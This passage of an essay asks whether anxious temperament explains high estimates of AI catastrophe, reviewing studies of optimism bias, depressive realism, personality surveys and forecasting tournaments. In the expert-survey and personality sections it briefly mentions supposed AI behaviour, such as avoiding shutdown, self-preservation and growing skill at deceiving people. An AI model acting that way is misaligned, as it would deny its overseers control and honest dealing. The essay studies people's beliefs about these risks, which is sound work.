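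If that is how most healthy people treat information, they will gradually come to think they are safer than they are. In 2014 Christoph Korn, Sharot and others reported that depressed patients did not favour good news in this way. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* describes an independent replication. When the events were misfortunes, healthy participants again responded more to good news than to bad, while depressed participants responded about equally to both. The replication also added good events, for which the results were less clear.

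Fear seems to have a similar effect. Neil Garrett, Sharot and colleagues reported in 2018 that the preference for good news disappeared when people felt threatened, in a laboratory and among firefighters on duty. The more anxious people felt, the more they took bad news into account. In another experiment, 58 people did the task outside the COVID-19 pandemic and 65 during it. The first group favoured good news, but this bias faded during the pandemic, and people's updating came closer to Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should change a probability.

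On this evidence, a frightened person treats a warning more fairly than a relaxed person does. But Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others argued in 2016 that the method can make unbiased people look biased. A non-smoker might think that the average person has a 10% chance of lung disease and that she has a 3% chance. If she then learns that the average is only 6%, this is good news, and she should lower her own estimate to perhaps 2%. But researchers using the method compare the 6% with her own 3%, so they record this as bad news and count her lower estimate as a refusal to accept it.

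The opposite error can also happen to people who think their own risk is above average. But if more people place themselves below average than above it, as Harris and Hahn would expect for rare misfortunes, the errors won't cancel out and the group will look optimistic.

Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the preference for good news survived several checks designed to answer this criticism. In another experiment, participants estimated both the average risk and their own risk of 80 misfortunes, so the researchers could tell what was news to them. Participants still changed their estimates less after bad news, and those changes were further from what Bayes' rule requires. But in 2022 Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn found a similar asymmetry for neutral events, which people had no reason to hope for or fear. That is hard to explain as optimism and suggests that some of the effect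 still comes from the method.

It remains uncertain how much ordinary people favour good news. Even if they do, someone who weighs good and bad news equally can still be wrong if their first estimate was much too high. The experiments also depend on telling people how often an event really happens on average, and nobody has that figure for AI catastrophes.

### Sadder but wiser?

The idea that unhappy people see the world more accurately is known as depressive realism. It comes from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, with the subtitle "Sadder but wiser?" Students could press a button or not press it, and a green light then either came on or didn't. Afterwards they estimated how much control they had over the light. The correct answer was the difference between two probabilities:

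$$\Delta P = P(\text{light} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{light} \mid \text{no press}).$$

If the light came on 75% of the time whatever they did, Δ*P* was zero and they had no control. Students who weren't depressed often thought they had a fair amount of control even then, while depressed students gave estimates close to the truth.

The result became famous, but the follow-ups were mixed. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a LessWrong post reviewing the early follow-ups, describes one as "a weak replication" and another as basically successful, except that the effect weakened as the situations became more like real life.

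In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies, with 7,305 participants, comparing the accuracy of depressed and non-depressed people's judgements. Depressed people were more accurate by a standardised difference of only 0.07. Both groups were too positive on average, depressed people by 0.14 and the others by 0.29. In studies that had an objective standard of accuracy, the depressed people's advantage was a negligible 0.03.

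Ten years later, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the original task with better measures in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (this Moore is Don Moore, of the University of California, Berkeley). They tested 248 people online and 134 students, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. The online participants with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more, the reverse of the 1979 result. Among the students, depression made little difference.

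*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), the largest review so far, combined 151 samples with a total of 33,043 participants and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate, with a standardised difference of 0.09. At that size, the average depressed person is less accurate than about 54% of people who aren't depressed, so knowing that someone is depressed tells you almost nothing about whether to trust their judgment.

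The results varied somewhat between tasks. Depressed people were more likely to do better when the task was about control, was analytically complex, or concerned themselves. They were more likely to do worse when the task was simple, concerned something other than themselves, or involved ambiguous social information, and when their depression was severe. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is analytically complex, which would favour depressed people, but it is only partly about oneself, which would not. We therefore can't tell from the review which way depression would affect the accuracy of someone's P(doom).

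Asia Research News titled its press release about this review *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, even though the results were mixed and the overall effect went slightly the other way. Yeung and colleagues also noticed that studies that did not mention the theory of depressive realism were more likely to find depressed people inaccurate. Researchers' expectations may have influenced how they designed their tasks or which results they emphasised.

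Some psychologists have also suggested that seeing yourself accurately is bad for your mental health. Bortolotti and Antrobus reviewed this idea in *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism* and noted that recent studies give reason for caution about it. In any case, a comforting belief could help someone cope and still be false.

### Matching precautions to danger

Anxiety might be useful even if it doesn't make people's probability estimates more accurate, because what people do about a risk matters too. In *To risk or not to risk*, Notebaert, Masschelein and colleagues tested whether anxious people take precautions at the right times. They screened 1,134 psychology students in Western Australia and chose 39 with high trait anxiety and 37 with low.

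On each trial, the students risked hearing a burst of loud noise through headphones. The shade of one rectangle showed how likely the noise was, from 20% to 100%, and the shade of another showed how loud it would be, from 60 to 100 decibels. They could spend a virtual coin to cancel the noise, but then had no coin for the next two trials, so it made sense to save the coin for trials when the noise was both likely and loud.

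Anxious students responded more strongly than the others to loudness, but not to likelihood. They were also somewhat better at combining the two. They were less inclined to spend the coin when the overall danger was small and more inclined to spend it when the danger was greatest. Notebaert and colleagues call this better calibration, by which they mean that the students' actions matched the danger more closely, not that their probability estimates matched how often events happened.

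This advantage was small. When likelihood and loudness both rose by one level, the chance of spending the coin rose beyond the sum of their separate effects by 3.5 percentage points among anxious students and 2.5 among the others. Adjusted for age and gender, the difference between the groups was 0.89 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.89). Anxious students probably matched their precautions to the danger a little better, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

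The rectangles showed the students each risk, so they did not have to estimate it. Someone could be very good at deciding what to do about a 60% risk and still mistake a 10% risk for a 60% one. Notebaert and colleagues also warn that the advantage could disappear or reverse in people with anxiety disorders. The anxious students' questionnaire scores were about as high as those of some patient groups, but the researchers had not selected them for having a disorder.

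On some trials, the students saw a rectangle with all five shades mixed up, which meant the computer would choose the likelihood or loudness at random. They tended to act as if an unknown loudness was below average, and perhaps an unknown likelihood too. Trait anxiety made no clear difference. If anxious people generally assumed the worst when they lacked information, they should have been readier to spend the coin on these trials. The result is a small piece of evidence against the idea that anxious people always assume danger when they don't know something. However, the students knew all five possibilities, so their uncertainty was much milder than uncertainty about the future of AI.

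### When there is nothing to count

In all of these experiments, someone could count how often an event happened. Patients could see whether a worry had come true, and a computer recorded the lights and noises. We have no such record for AI catastrophes, so nobody can check directly whether anxious people's estimates are too high, calm people's are too low, or both.

The eventual outcome won't settle the question either. Suppose a calm person gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and an anxious person gives 50%. Humanity's survival would favour the calm person by 1.9 to 1, because they gave it a 95% chance and the anxious person gave it 50%. Getting heads on a single toss is slightly stronger evidence that a coin always lands on heads rather than being fair. Extinction would favour the anxious person by 10 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence. If the two estimates were 5%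 and 10%, survival would favour the calm person by only about 1.06 to 1.

To correct anxious people's AI estimates using the errors they make about everyday events, we would need to know that the same errors carry over, and the evidence gives little reason to assume they do. Patients with generalised anxiety disorder overestimated how likely their own worries were to come true, but sometimes only when they answered by gut feeling. Depressed people were too pessimistic about good events, but their errors about bad events went in both directions. We would also need to know what to correct towards, since lowering an anxious person's estimate to match a calm person's only makes sense if the calm person's is more accurate.

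It is more practical to check people's forecasts on related questions that have answers, such as when an AI system will pass a particular test or how many serious accidents companies will report next year. Someone whose probabilities match the results over a few hundred such questions deserves more trust on AI in general, whether or not they are anxious. That record would be better evidence about their judgment than a personality questionnaire, although it would not prove them right about extinction, which depends on things that no short-term question covers.

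Thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for world events as part of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency began in 2011. The most accurate forecasters tended to score higher on intelligence tests, know more about politics, be more open-minded and update their forecasts more often. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of whether trait anxiety predicts accuracy, so the claim that anxious people are worse at forecasting world events is still a guess.

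Such a test would not be difficult to run. Forecasters could fill in an anxiety questionnaire before a tournament, preferably one that separates anxiety from depression, and then answer equal numbers of questions about good and bad outcomes. Suppose the bad outcomes happened 20% of the time. If the more anxious forecasters had given them a 30% chance and the calmer ones 20%, critics would have evidence that the anxious forecasters overestimated the risk. If the calmer ones had given 10%, both groups would be wrong, because the calmer forecasters would have underestimated it.

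## Are people who fear AI catastrophe more anxious than others?

The temperament argument holds only if people with high AI risk estimates are markedly more anxious than everyone else. The obvious way to check is to ask a few thousand people for their P(doom) and give them a trait anxiety questionnaire. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports P(doom) estimates from 664 engineering students, who answered on a scale from 0 to 100 and split strikingly between low and high answers. The researchers looked for differences by demographics and academic background, and found one in socioeconomic status. They did not include a short personality test, which would have taken the students perhaps another minute.

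Nobody seems to have published a comparison of anxiety and P(doom) among AI researchers, forecasters or the online communities that worry most about AI. Psychologists studying attitudes to AI have mostly measured neuroticism rather than trait anxiety, and have mostly asked students and members of the public how they feel about AI, not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Worry about an AI takeover

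The study of the public most relevant to this question is *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. They recruited 402 US residents online in June 2023 (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Some first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Everyone then said how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and filled in questionnaires about their personality, self-esteem and loneliness.

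Most people disagreed with the worried statements. People higher in neuroticism and lonelier people tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favourably. Agreeable, sociable and technically minded people viewed it more favourably.

The direction of this result fits the temperament argument, but agreeing that you worry about something is different from thinking it probable. Neurotic people are by definition prone to worry, so we should expect some link with neuroticism even if neuroticism had no effect on how probable people think a catastrophe is.

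The link could also be weak. In a sample of 402, a correlation of only 0.1 is statistically significant, and at that strength neuroticism would share 1% of its variance with views of AI. The personality test had only two items for neuroticism, in which people rated themselves as "anxious, easily upset" and as "calm, emotionally stable". Such a short test contains a lot of random error, so the true link could be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

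An earlier survey of 325 people came closer to measuring P(doom), because participants estimated probabilities as well as reporting their feelings. They judged scenarios, taken from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI becomes better at deceiving people as it becomes more intelligent. They also took tests of the Big Five traits and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy.

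Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how risky people thought present-day kinds of AI were, even after the researchers controlled for the Big Five, including neuroticism. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, the Dark Triad traits were also related to how they judged the risk from the more general AI in Bostrom's scenarios. Perhaps people who are willing to manipulate others find it easier to imagine a machine doing so. If so, temperament does affect estimates of AI risk, but the trait to look for is a willingness to manipulate others rather than anxiety.

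### Fear of robots and dislike of AI

More researchers have studied general fear of AI, or attitudes to it, than fear of AI catastrophe. Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 Arab participants. They described uses of AI that differed in whether people could opt out and whether the use was already widely accepted. More neurotic participants were more fearful, where "fear" covered ethical concerns and perceived risks. But personality had less influence overall than the researchers had expected.

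*From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations from a July 2023 survey of 1,849 Arabic speakers in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, with an average age of 21. Participants rated how afraid they were of four things, including "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". They also answered questions about intolerance of uncertainty, which is difficulty coping with unclear or unpredictable situations. It is common in people with anxiety disorders, but it isn't the same as trait anxiety.

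Fear of robots and AI correlated at 0.24 with the first part of the uncertainty questionnaire, which is about needing to know what will happen, and at 0.20 with the second, which is about being unable to act when things are unclear. Intolerance of uncertainty thus shared only 4% to 6% of its variance with fear of AI. The difference between nationalities was at least as large. Lebanese participants were about 0.38 standard deviations more afraid than Saudi participants, while participants one standard deviation above average on the need to know what will happen were, on average, only 0.24 standard deviations more afraid. However, participants had passed the survey link to one another online, so they may not be typical of their countries.

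Someone who can't bear uncertainty might also be frightened of AI without thinking disaster is likely. If not knowing is what upsets them, a 1% chance of catastrophe could trouble them nearly as much as a 10% chance.

*The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that more neurotic students tended to have more objections to AI. Among 253 students in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu, neuroticism had a correlation of −0.26 with scores for "negative attitudes". The correlation is negative because the researchers scored the negative statements in reverse, giving 1 point for "strongly agree" and 5 for "strongly disagree", so a high score meant that a student tolerated AI's shortcomings.

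Qi and colleagues found no clear correlation (−0.04) between neuroticism and how far the same students agreed with positive statements about AI. More neurotic students seem to have seen more wrong with AI without seeing less good in it. Booth and Sharma found a similar pattern in how anxious students judged bad and good events. Qi and colleagues excluded anyone with current mental health difficulties or in psychological treatment. That probably removed some of the most anxious students, which would tend to make the correlation smaller than it is among students in general.

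Other student surveys are less consistent. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, also from China, reports that more neurotic students were slightly more concerned about data privacy and security, but does not report that they differed in their other opinions of AI. It compared several opinions with five traits, so one small link could easily be chance. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that both neurotic and agreeable students had more negative than positive attitudes, although agreeable students were among AI's supporters in most of the other research. Either nursing students really are different, or there has been some confusion about the direction in which these scales are scored.

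People can also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to danger. *Attitudes towards AI* describes an experiment in which more neurotic people felt more eeriness after encountering a lifelike robot. Finding a robot creepy would lower someone's score on an attitude questionnaire, but it doesn't mean they expect AI to cause harm.

These studies suggest that more neurotic people are somewhat more afraid of AI and more critical of it. Where researchers report a correlation, it is perhaps 0.2 to 0.25. At 0.25, the tenth of people who fear AI most would score on average about 0.44 standard deviations above the mean on neuroticism, higher than about two-thirds of the population. That difference is real but modest, and it concerns fear of AI in general, which includes fear of losing a job to it.

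### Worry about oneself and about society

Anxious people give higher probability estimates mostly for their own misfortunes, as the students' answers about Sam showed. Worry about AI usually focuses more on society. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 US adults in October 2025. In it, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives. While 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

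If worry about AI came mainly from anxious people's sense that they themselves are in danger, we might expect more people to say they worry most about themselves. But people may find it more respectable to say they worry about society, or may assume that others will be hit harder. The survey didn't measure anxiety, so we can't tell from it whether anxious people followed the same pattern as everyone else.

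### Why "AI anxiety" scores can't settle the question

Dozens of questionnaires are now intended to measure AI anxiety, but a high score isn't evidence of an anxious temperament, because the questions are about AI rather than anxiety in general. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults with items such as "I feel uneasy about the increasing role of AI in daily life." One group of items was about "cybernetic revolt", the fear that AI systems will act on their own or dominate humans.

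People who think AI is likely to escape human control will score high on questions like these, even if they are calm about everything else. A correlation between P(doom) and AI anxiety therefore wouldn't show that people with high estimates have an anxious temperament. Trait anxiety questionnaires avoid this problem because their questions aren't about AI.

Uğur and Dursun conclude that psychological dispositions explain AI anxiety better than demographics do. But the two strongest predictors were fear of surveillance and misuse of technology, and a sense that people overlook AI's risks to society. Both are largely opinions about technology. General AI anxiety was also slightly higher among people who used AI than among those who didn't, which counts against the idea that the fear comes mostly from unfamiliarity.

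A total score can also combine fears that have little in common. The scale in *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, covers anxiety about learning to use AI and about losing work to it, among other things. Students with more AI anxiety were less optimistic about their careers (r = −0.46). Young musicians have fairly obvious reasons to worry about AI's effect on their careers that are unrelated to extinction.

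Psychologists have also given the opposite attitude a clinical-sounding name. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* studies "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI that neglects its dangers, in 543 people. Their scores overlapped strongly with their answers to single questions about how positively and negatively they saw AI. So this scale, too, may mostly measure an opinion of AI, and calling that opinion "overly optimistic" assumes we already know how dangerous AI is.

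### Effective altruists and AI safety researchers

The critics are usually thinking of a group of people, many of whom belong to the effective altruism movement or work on AI safety. Two surveys have measured the personalities of people in this group, and their results conflict.

In 2018, about 1,500 effective altruists took the same ten-item personality test that Guingrich and Graziano later used. Willem Sleegers and David Moss of Rethink Priorities reported the results about six years later in *EA survey personality traits in the EA community*. Sleegers and Moss compared effective altruists with members of the public of the same age and sex, because young people and men tend to answer such tests differently from others. Men in the movement scored lower on neuroticism than other men. Among men aged 21 to 30, the standardised difference was 0.39, which means the average male effective altruist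 of that age was less neurotic than about 65% of men his age.

Sleegers and Moss also tested whether personality predicted which causes people thought the movement should prioritise. They subtracted each person's average rating for global poverty and mental health from their average rating for AI and other threats to humanity's future. Personality made only a small difference. People who prioritised the long-term threats scored slightly lower on some measures of empathy, but neuroticism had no clear link to people's priorities. With about 1,500 people, the study would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.15.

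Someone might give AI catastrophe only a 1% chance and still think it the most important problem in the world, so how highly people prioritize it doesn't show how likely they think it is. Sleegers and Moss also note that links between traits and opinions can look weaker in a group whose members are already alike. Still, this is the largest data set on the people the critics have in mind, and it doesn't support the temperament argument.

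The other survey points the opposite way. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) questioned about 125 researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. All three work at AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds about 250 effective altruists and reports that both groups were significantly more neurotic than the general population. It suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to these causes.

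The "general population" in this comparison was a sample of people in Brazil, as Sleegers and Moss point out. People in different countries can answer personality questions differently, so the result may partly reflect nationality. But about nine in ten of the alignment researchers were men, who tend to score lower on neuroticism than women. That should have made the researchers score lower than a mixed population, so their higher score is harder to dismiss.

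Personality helped predict the researchers' opinions about alignment better than chance. The most useful predictor of whether they supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development was how much they valued individual liberty, not how neurotic they were. Leaders of alignment organisations were also unusually optimistic by temperament, agreeing with statements such as that they see the glass as half full.

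Neither survey compares neuroticism with P(doom), and effective altruists are an imperfect substitute for people who fear AI, since those in the AE Studio survey generally rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which often discusses AI risk. It doesn't report whether anxious readers see AI differently, but it offers about 5,500 readers' answers for download, which might help answer that question.

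A LessWrong user who suspected that temperament explained disagreements about AI asked readers to describe their own. One respondent, who put the risk far higher than most people would, was a former professional poker player who enjoyed climbing and scuba diving and reported very low neuroticism. The user who asked was also highly concerned about AI, but was prone to anxiety and had previously had obsessive-compulsive disorder. A handful of volunteers can't establish a pattern, but they do show that people who are prone to anxiety and people who aren't can both be highly concerned about AI.

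### When the belief comes first

Even a clear correlation between neuroticism and P(doom) could arise because expecting catastrophe makes people anxious. Personality tests are meant to measure lasting traits, but a small change in someone's answers can noticeably change their score. Suppose worry about AI moves people one step up the seven-point scale for "anxious, easily upset" and doesn't affect their answer about being calm. Their neuroticism score, which is the average of the two items, rises by half a point, or about a third of the standard deviation of 1.53 in the 2018 survey. If half of the people in a study were worried enough to answer this way, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.16 between worry and neuroticism. If only a tenth were, the correlation would be about 0.10.

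In the discussion under the 2018 results, Moss doubts that this happens much, because personality is fairly stable and he would be surprised if belonging to the movement greatly changed how people describe themselves. In 2023, most of the general public disagreed that they worried about an AI takeover, so few can have been frightened enough for it to affect their scores. Reverse causation is more plausible for people who think about AI catastrophe every working day.

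*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* describes a survey in which 54% of people working on AI safety reported anxiety or worry, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 22% feared death. Few respondents seemed to have clinical anxiety or depression, and the post attributes much of the strain to the work. Its author found it stressful to try to prevent a disaster that the rest of the world seemed determined to bring about. The 54% figure therefore doesn't prove that the field attracts anxious people.

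The danger of AI may not be the main cause of the anxiety either. One reader compared the figures with those for early-career academics, who also report a lot of anxiety, and suggested that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers could explain much of it. Many people in AI safety move between fellowships that last only a few months, and such insecure work could make them anxious whatever they thought about AI.

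These pressures may also keep anxious people out. A reader of the 2018 results compared effective altruists to air traffic controllers, who have stressful jobs but may be calmer than average by temperament, because nervous people avoid the work or fail the psychological tests. If so, people in the field could feel anxious despite a calm temperament, and a survey that asked only how they felt that month would be misleading about their temperament.

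A third factor could also cause both anxiety and fear of AI. Women tend to score higher on neuroticism, and Kerbage and colleagues and Travis M. both found that women were slightly more worried about AI. But this can't explain much of the link. If women scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on neuroticism and 0.2 higher on fear of AI, those differences would produce a correlation of only about 0.02. Loneliness or hours spent reading alarming news might matter more.

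Existing data could help show whether an anxious temperament or fear of AI came first. Long-running surveys such as Germany's Socio-Economic Panel measured people's personalities years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fear of ChatGPT can't have influenced how neurotic someone said they were in 2017. If the old scores predicted people's P(doom) today about as well as new scores did, temperament probably came first. If only the new scores predicted it, fear of AI or something else more recent would better explain the link.

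### What goes with experts' views

Much of the research on experts examines their knowledge and beliefs rather than their personalities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published papers or professional experience in AI. They rated their familiarity with ideas from machine learning and AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements about the risks.

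The experts tended towards one of two views. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and simply switch off if it misbehaves. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. The table shows average agreement with four of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
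| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-surpassing AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. It is central to many arguments for a high P(doom), yet 63% of the experts had at most heard of it. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with technical ideas from machine learning, so a sceptic could reply that they knew less about how the systems work.

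These figures come from a small and unusual sample. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and people with strong opinions about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. All nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

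As with anxiety, it is unclear whether familiarity with AI safety affects concern or results from it. Field thinks unfamiliarity with safety research influences how experts assess the risk. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who take jobs in AI safety will learn its vocabulary whether or not it changes their minds. Travis M. found that how much members of the public said they knew about AI did not predict how concerned they were, though knowing about AI in general is different from knowing the arguments that it might be dangerous.

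Temperament could still play a part. Worriers say they look for more information, so a worried computer scientist might be more likely than a calm one to read the arguments about instrumental convergence, find them convincing, and end up with a higher P(doom). Field's survey did not measure anxiety, so it can't show how often that happens.

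## Could temperament explain how far apart AI risk estimates are?

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people, half of them sceptical about AI risk and half concerned, to spend eight weeks arguing about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two sides barely changed their views, which led one reader to wonder whether neuroticism explained their disagreement.

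Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events over short periods, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. In an earlier tournament, all 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. A catastrophe counted as existential if it killed everyone or caused a collapse lasting at least a million years.

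The participants debated on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The median sceptic took part for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
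|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how governments were responding to AI.

These estimates date from just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer ones from a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Humanity could recover from that, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

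### How far could anxiety move an estimate?

In log-odds, the concerned group's final median is −1.39 and the sceptics' is −6.72, a gap of about 5.3 units.

If anxiety affects estimates in a straight-line way, the expected shift is

$$\text{shift} = r \times s \times z,$$

where *r* is the correlation between trait anxiety and the estimates, *s* is the standard deviation of people's estimates in log-odds, and *z* is the difference in anxiety in standard deviations.

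Suppose that the correlation *r* is 0.3, that anxiety causes all of it, and that the spread *s* is 2. If the typical estimate were 5%, that spread would put about two-thirds of people between 0.7% and 28%. The spread is a guess, and the correlation is probably too high for AI risk, since it comes from people's estimates of their own misfortunes.

On these assumptions, one standard deviation of anxiety shifts an estimate by 0.6 log-odds units. Being that much calmer would lower a concerned forecaster's estimate from 20% to about 12%, and being that much more anxious would raise a sceptic's from 0.12% to about 0.22%.

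For anxiety to produce the whole gap of 5.3 units, the concerned group would have to be about nine standard deviations more anxious than the sceptics. That isn't possible on the usual trait anxiety questionnaire, where scores run from 20 to 80 with a standard deviation of roughly 10. The highest possible score is only about six standard deviations above the lowest.

The table shows what one standard deviation of anxiety would do under other assumptions.

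| Correlation | Spread (log-odds) | 20% would fall to | 0.12% would rise to | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 16% | 0.16% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 12% | 0.22% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 9% | 0.29% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8% | 0.33% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5% | 0.54% | 28% |

The effect looks larger in percentage points than in log-odds. Going from 20% to 12% covers 40% of the distance between the two groups, and that difference should matter to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. But 12% is still about a hundred times the sceptics' figure, so most of the disagreement would remain.

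Other factors move estimates by much more than 0.6 units. The 2026 experts gave a median estimate of 2% when asked to imagine one speed of progress and 10% when asked to imagine another, a difference of 1.7 units. One concerned participant in 2023 went from 60% to 30% within the two months, a fall of about 1.3 units, partly because the public and politicians had begun to take the risk seriously.

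The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduces the results of its 2022 tournament, a reader points out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower, a shift of nearly 14 units, when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that it was probably smaller for the experts and superforecasters, who were more used to such questions.

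Some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may come from how people use very small numbers. The sceptics' final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a range of about 10 log-odds units, nearly twice the gap between the two groups' medians. Differences in fear among the sceptics seem unlikely to explain so wide a range. More likely, few people have a firm sense of the difference between one in a million and one in ten thousand.

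### People at the extremes

But critics have in mind the people with the highest estimates. Even if anxiety correlates only weakly with risk estimates, that group can be noticeably more anxious than average.

Suppose the correlation between trait anxiety and P(doom) is 0.2, roughly what researchers have found between neuroticism and fear of AI, and both quantities follow bell curves. People whose estimates are more than two standard deviations above the mean, about the top 2%, would have estimates averaging 2.37 standard deviations above it. Their anxiety would average 0.2 × 2.37, or about 0.47 standard deviations above the mean. About a fifth of them would be among the most anxious tenth of the population, twice as many as in a random group. At a correlation of 0.3, that share would be about 28%.

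Critics may therefore be right that anxious people are over-represented among those with extreme estimates. But at a correlation of 0.2, four out of five people with extreme estimates would not be in the most anxious tenth, and nearly a third would be calmer than average.

The people with the lowest estimates would be unusually calm by the same amount. The two extremes would score 0.95 standard deviations apart on anxiety questionnaires, which most psychologists would call a large difference. But their estimates would be 4.75 standard deviations apart, and the difference in anxiety would produce only 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 standard deviations of that gap, or 4%.

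In general, if researchers choose two groups for their high and low estimates, anxiety produces only *r*² of the gap between them, where *r* is the correlation between anxiety and the estimates, even if the whole correlation is causal. The institute chose its groups in roughly this way. With a correlation of 0.3 and a spread of 2 units, the concerned group should be about 0.8 standard deviations more anxious than the sceptics, which would account for about 0.5 of the 5.3 units. For anxiety to produce half the gap, the correlation would have to be 0.71. Even the Istanbul students' ratings of their own misfortunes correlated with anxious symptoms at only 0.52.

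A second kind of selection could affect which worried people get noticed. Among people who all put the risk at 20%, the anxious ones may be more likely to quit their jobs over it, post warnings, or spend their evenings on forums. Someone who knows the debate mainly from social media would then see an unusually anxious sample of the people who worry about AI. But anxious people also tend to avoid what frightens them, so some of them may stay away from the subject. In the largest survey of effective altruists, the men were less neurotic than other men their age, which suggests that selection doesn't always favour anxious people.

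### Do the worried see danger everywhere?

The best evidence that a general outlook affects these estimates comes from the 2022 tournament, where participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. We would expect this pattern if some people have a general sense that the world is fragile.

Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but that measure makes disagreements about small risks look small. The median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For extinction from nuclear war, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes 0.55% for the experts and 0.074% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about seven. The experts were higher on both risks by a similar factor, which fits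 a general difference in outlook, or in how people use small numbers, better than a disagreement only about AI. For example, some people may write 1% when they mean "very unlikely", while others write 0.01%.

The 2023 groups, however, agreed about a good deal. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance, and the median sceptic 90%, that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. For a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population, the medians were 40% and 30% respectively. The gap is 0.4 log-odds units, compared with 5.3 for existential catastrophe by 2100. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Sceptics who give a 30% chance to disasters on that scale are not obviously complacent by temperament.

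Rosenberg and colleagues found that much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

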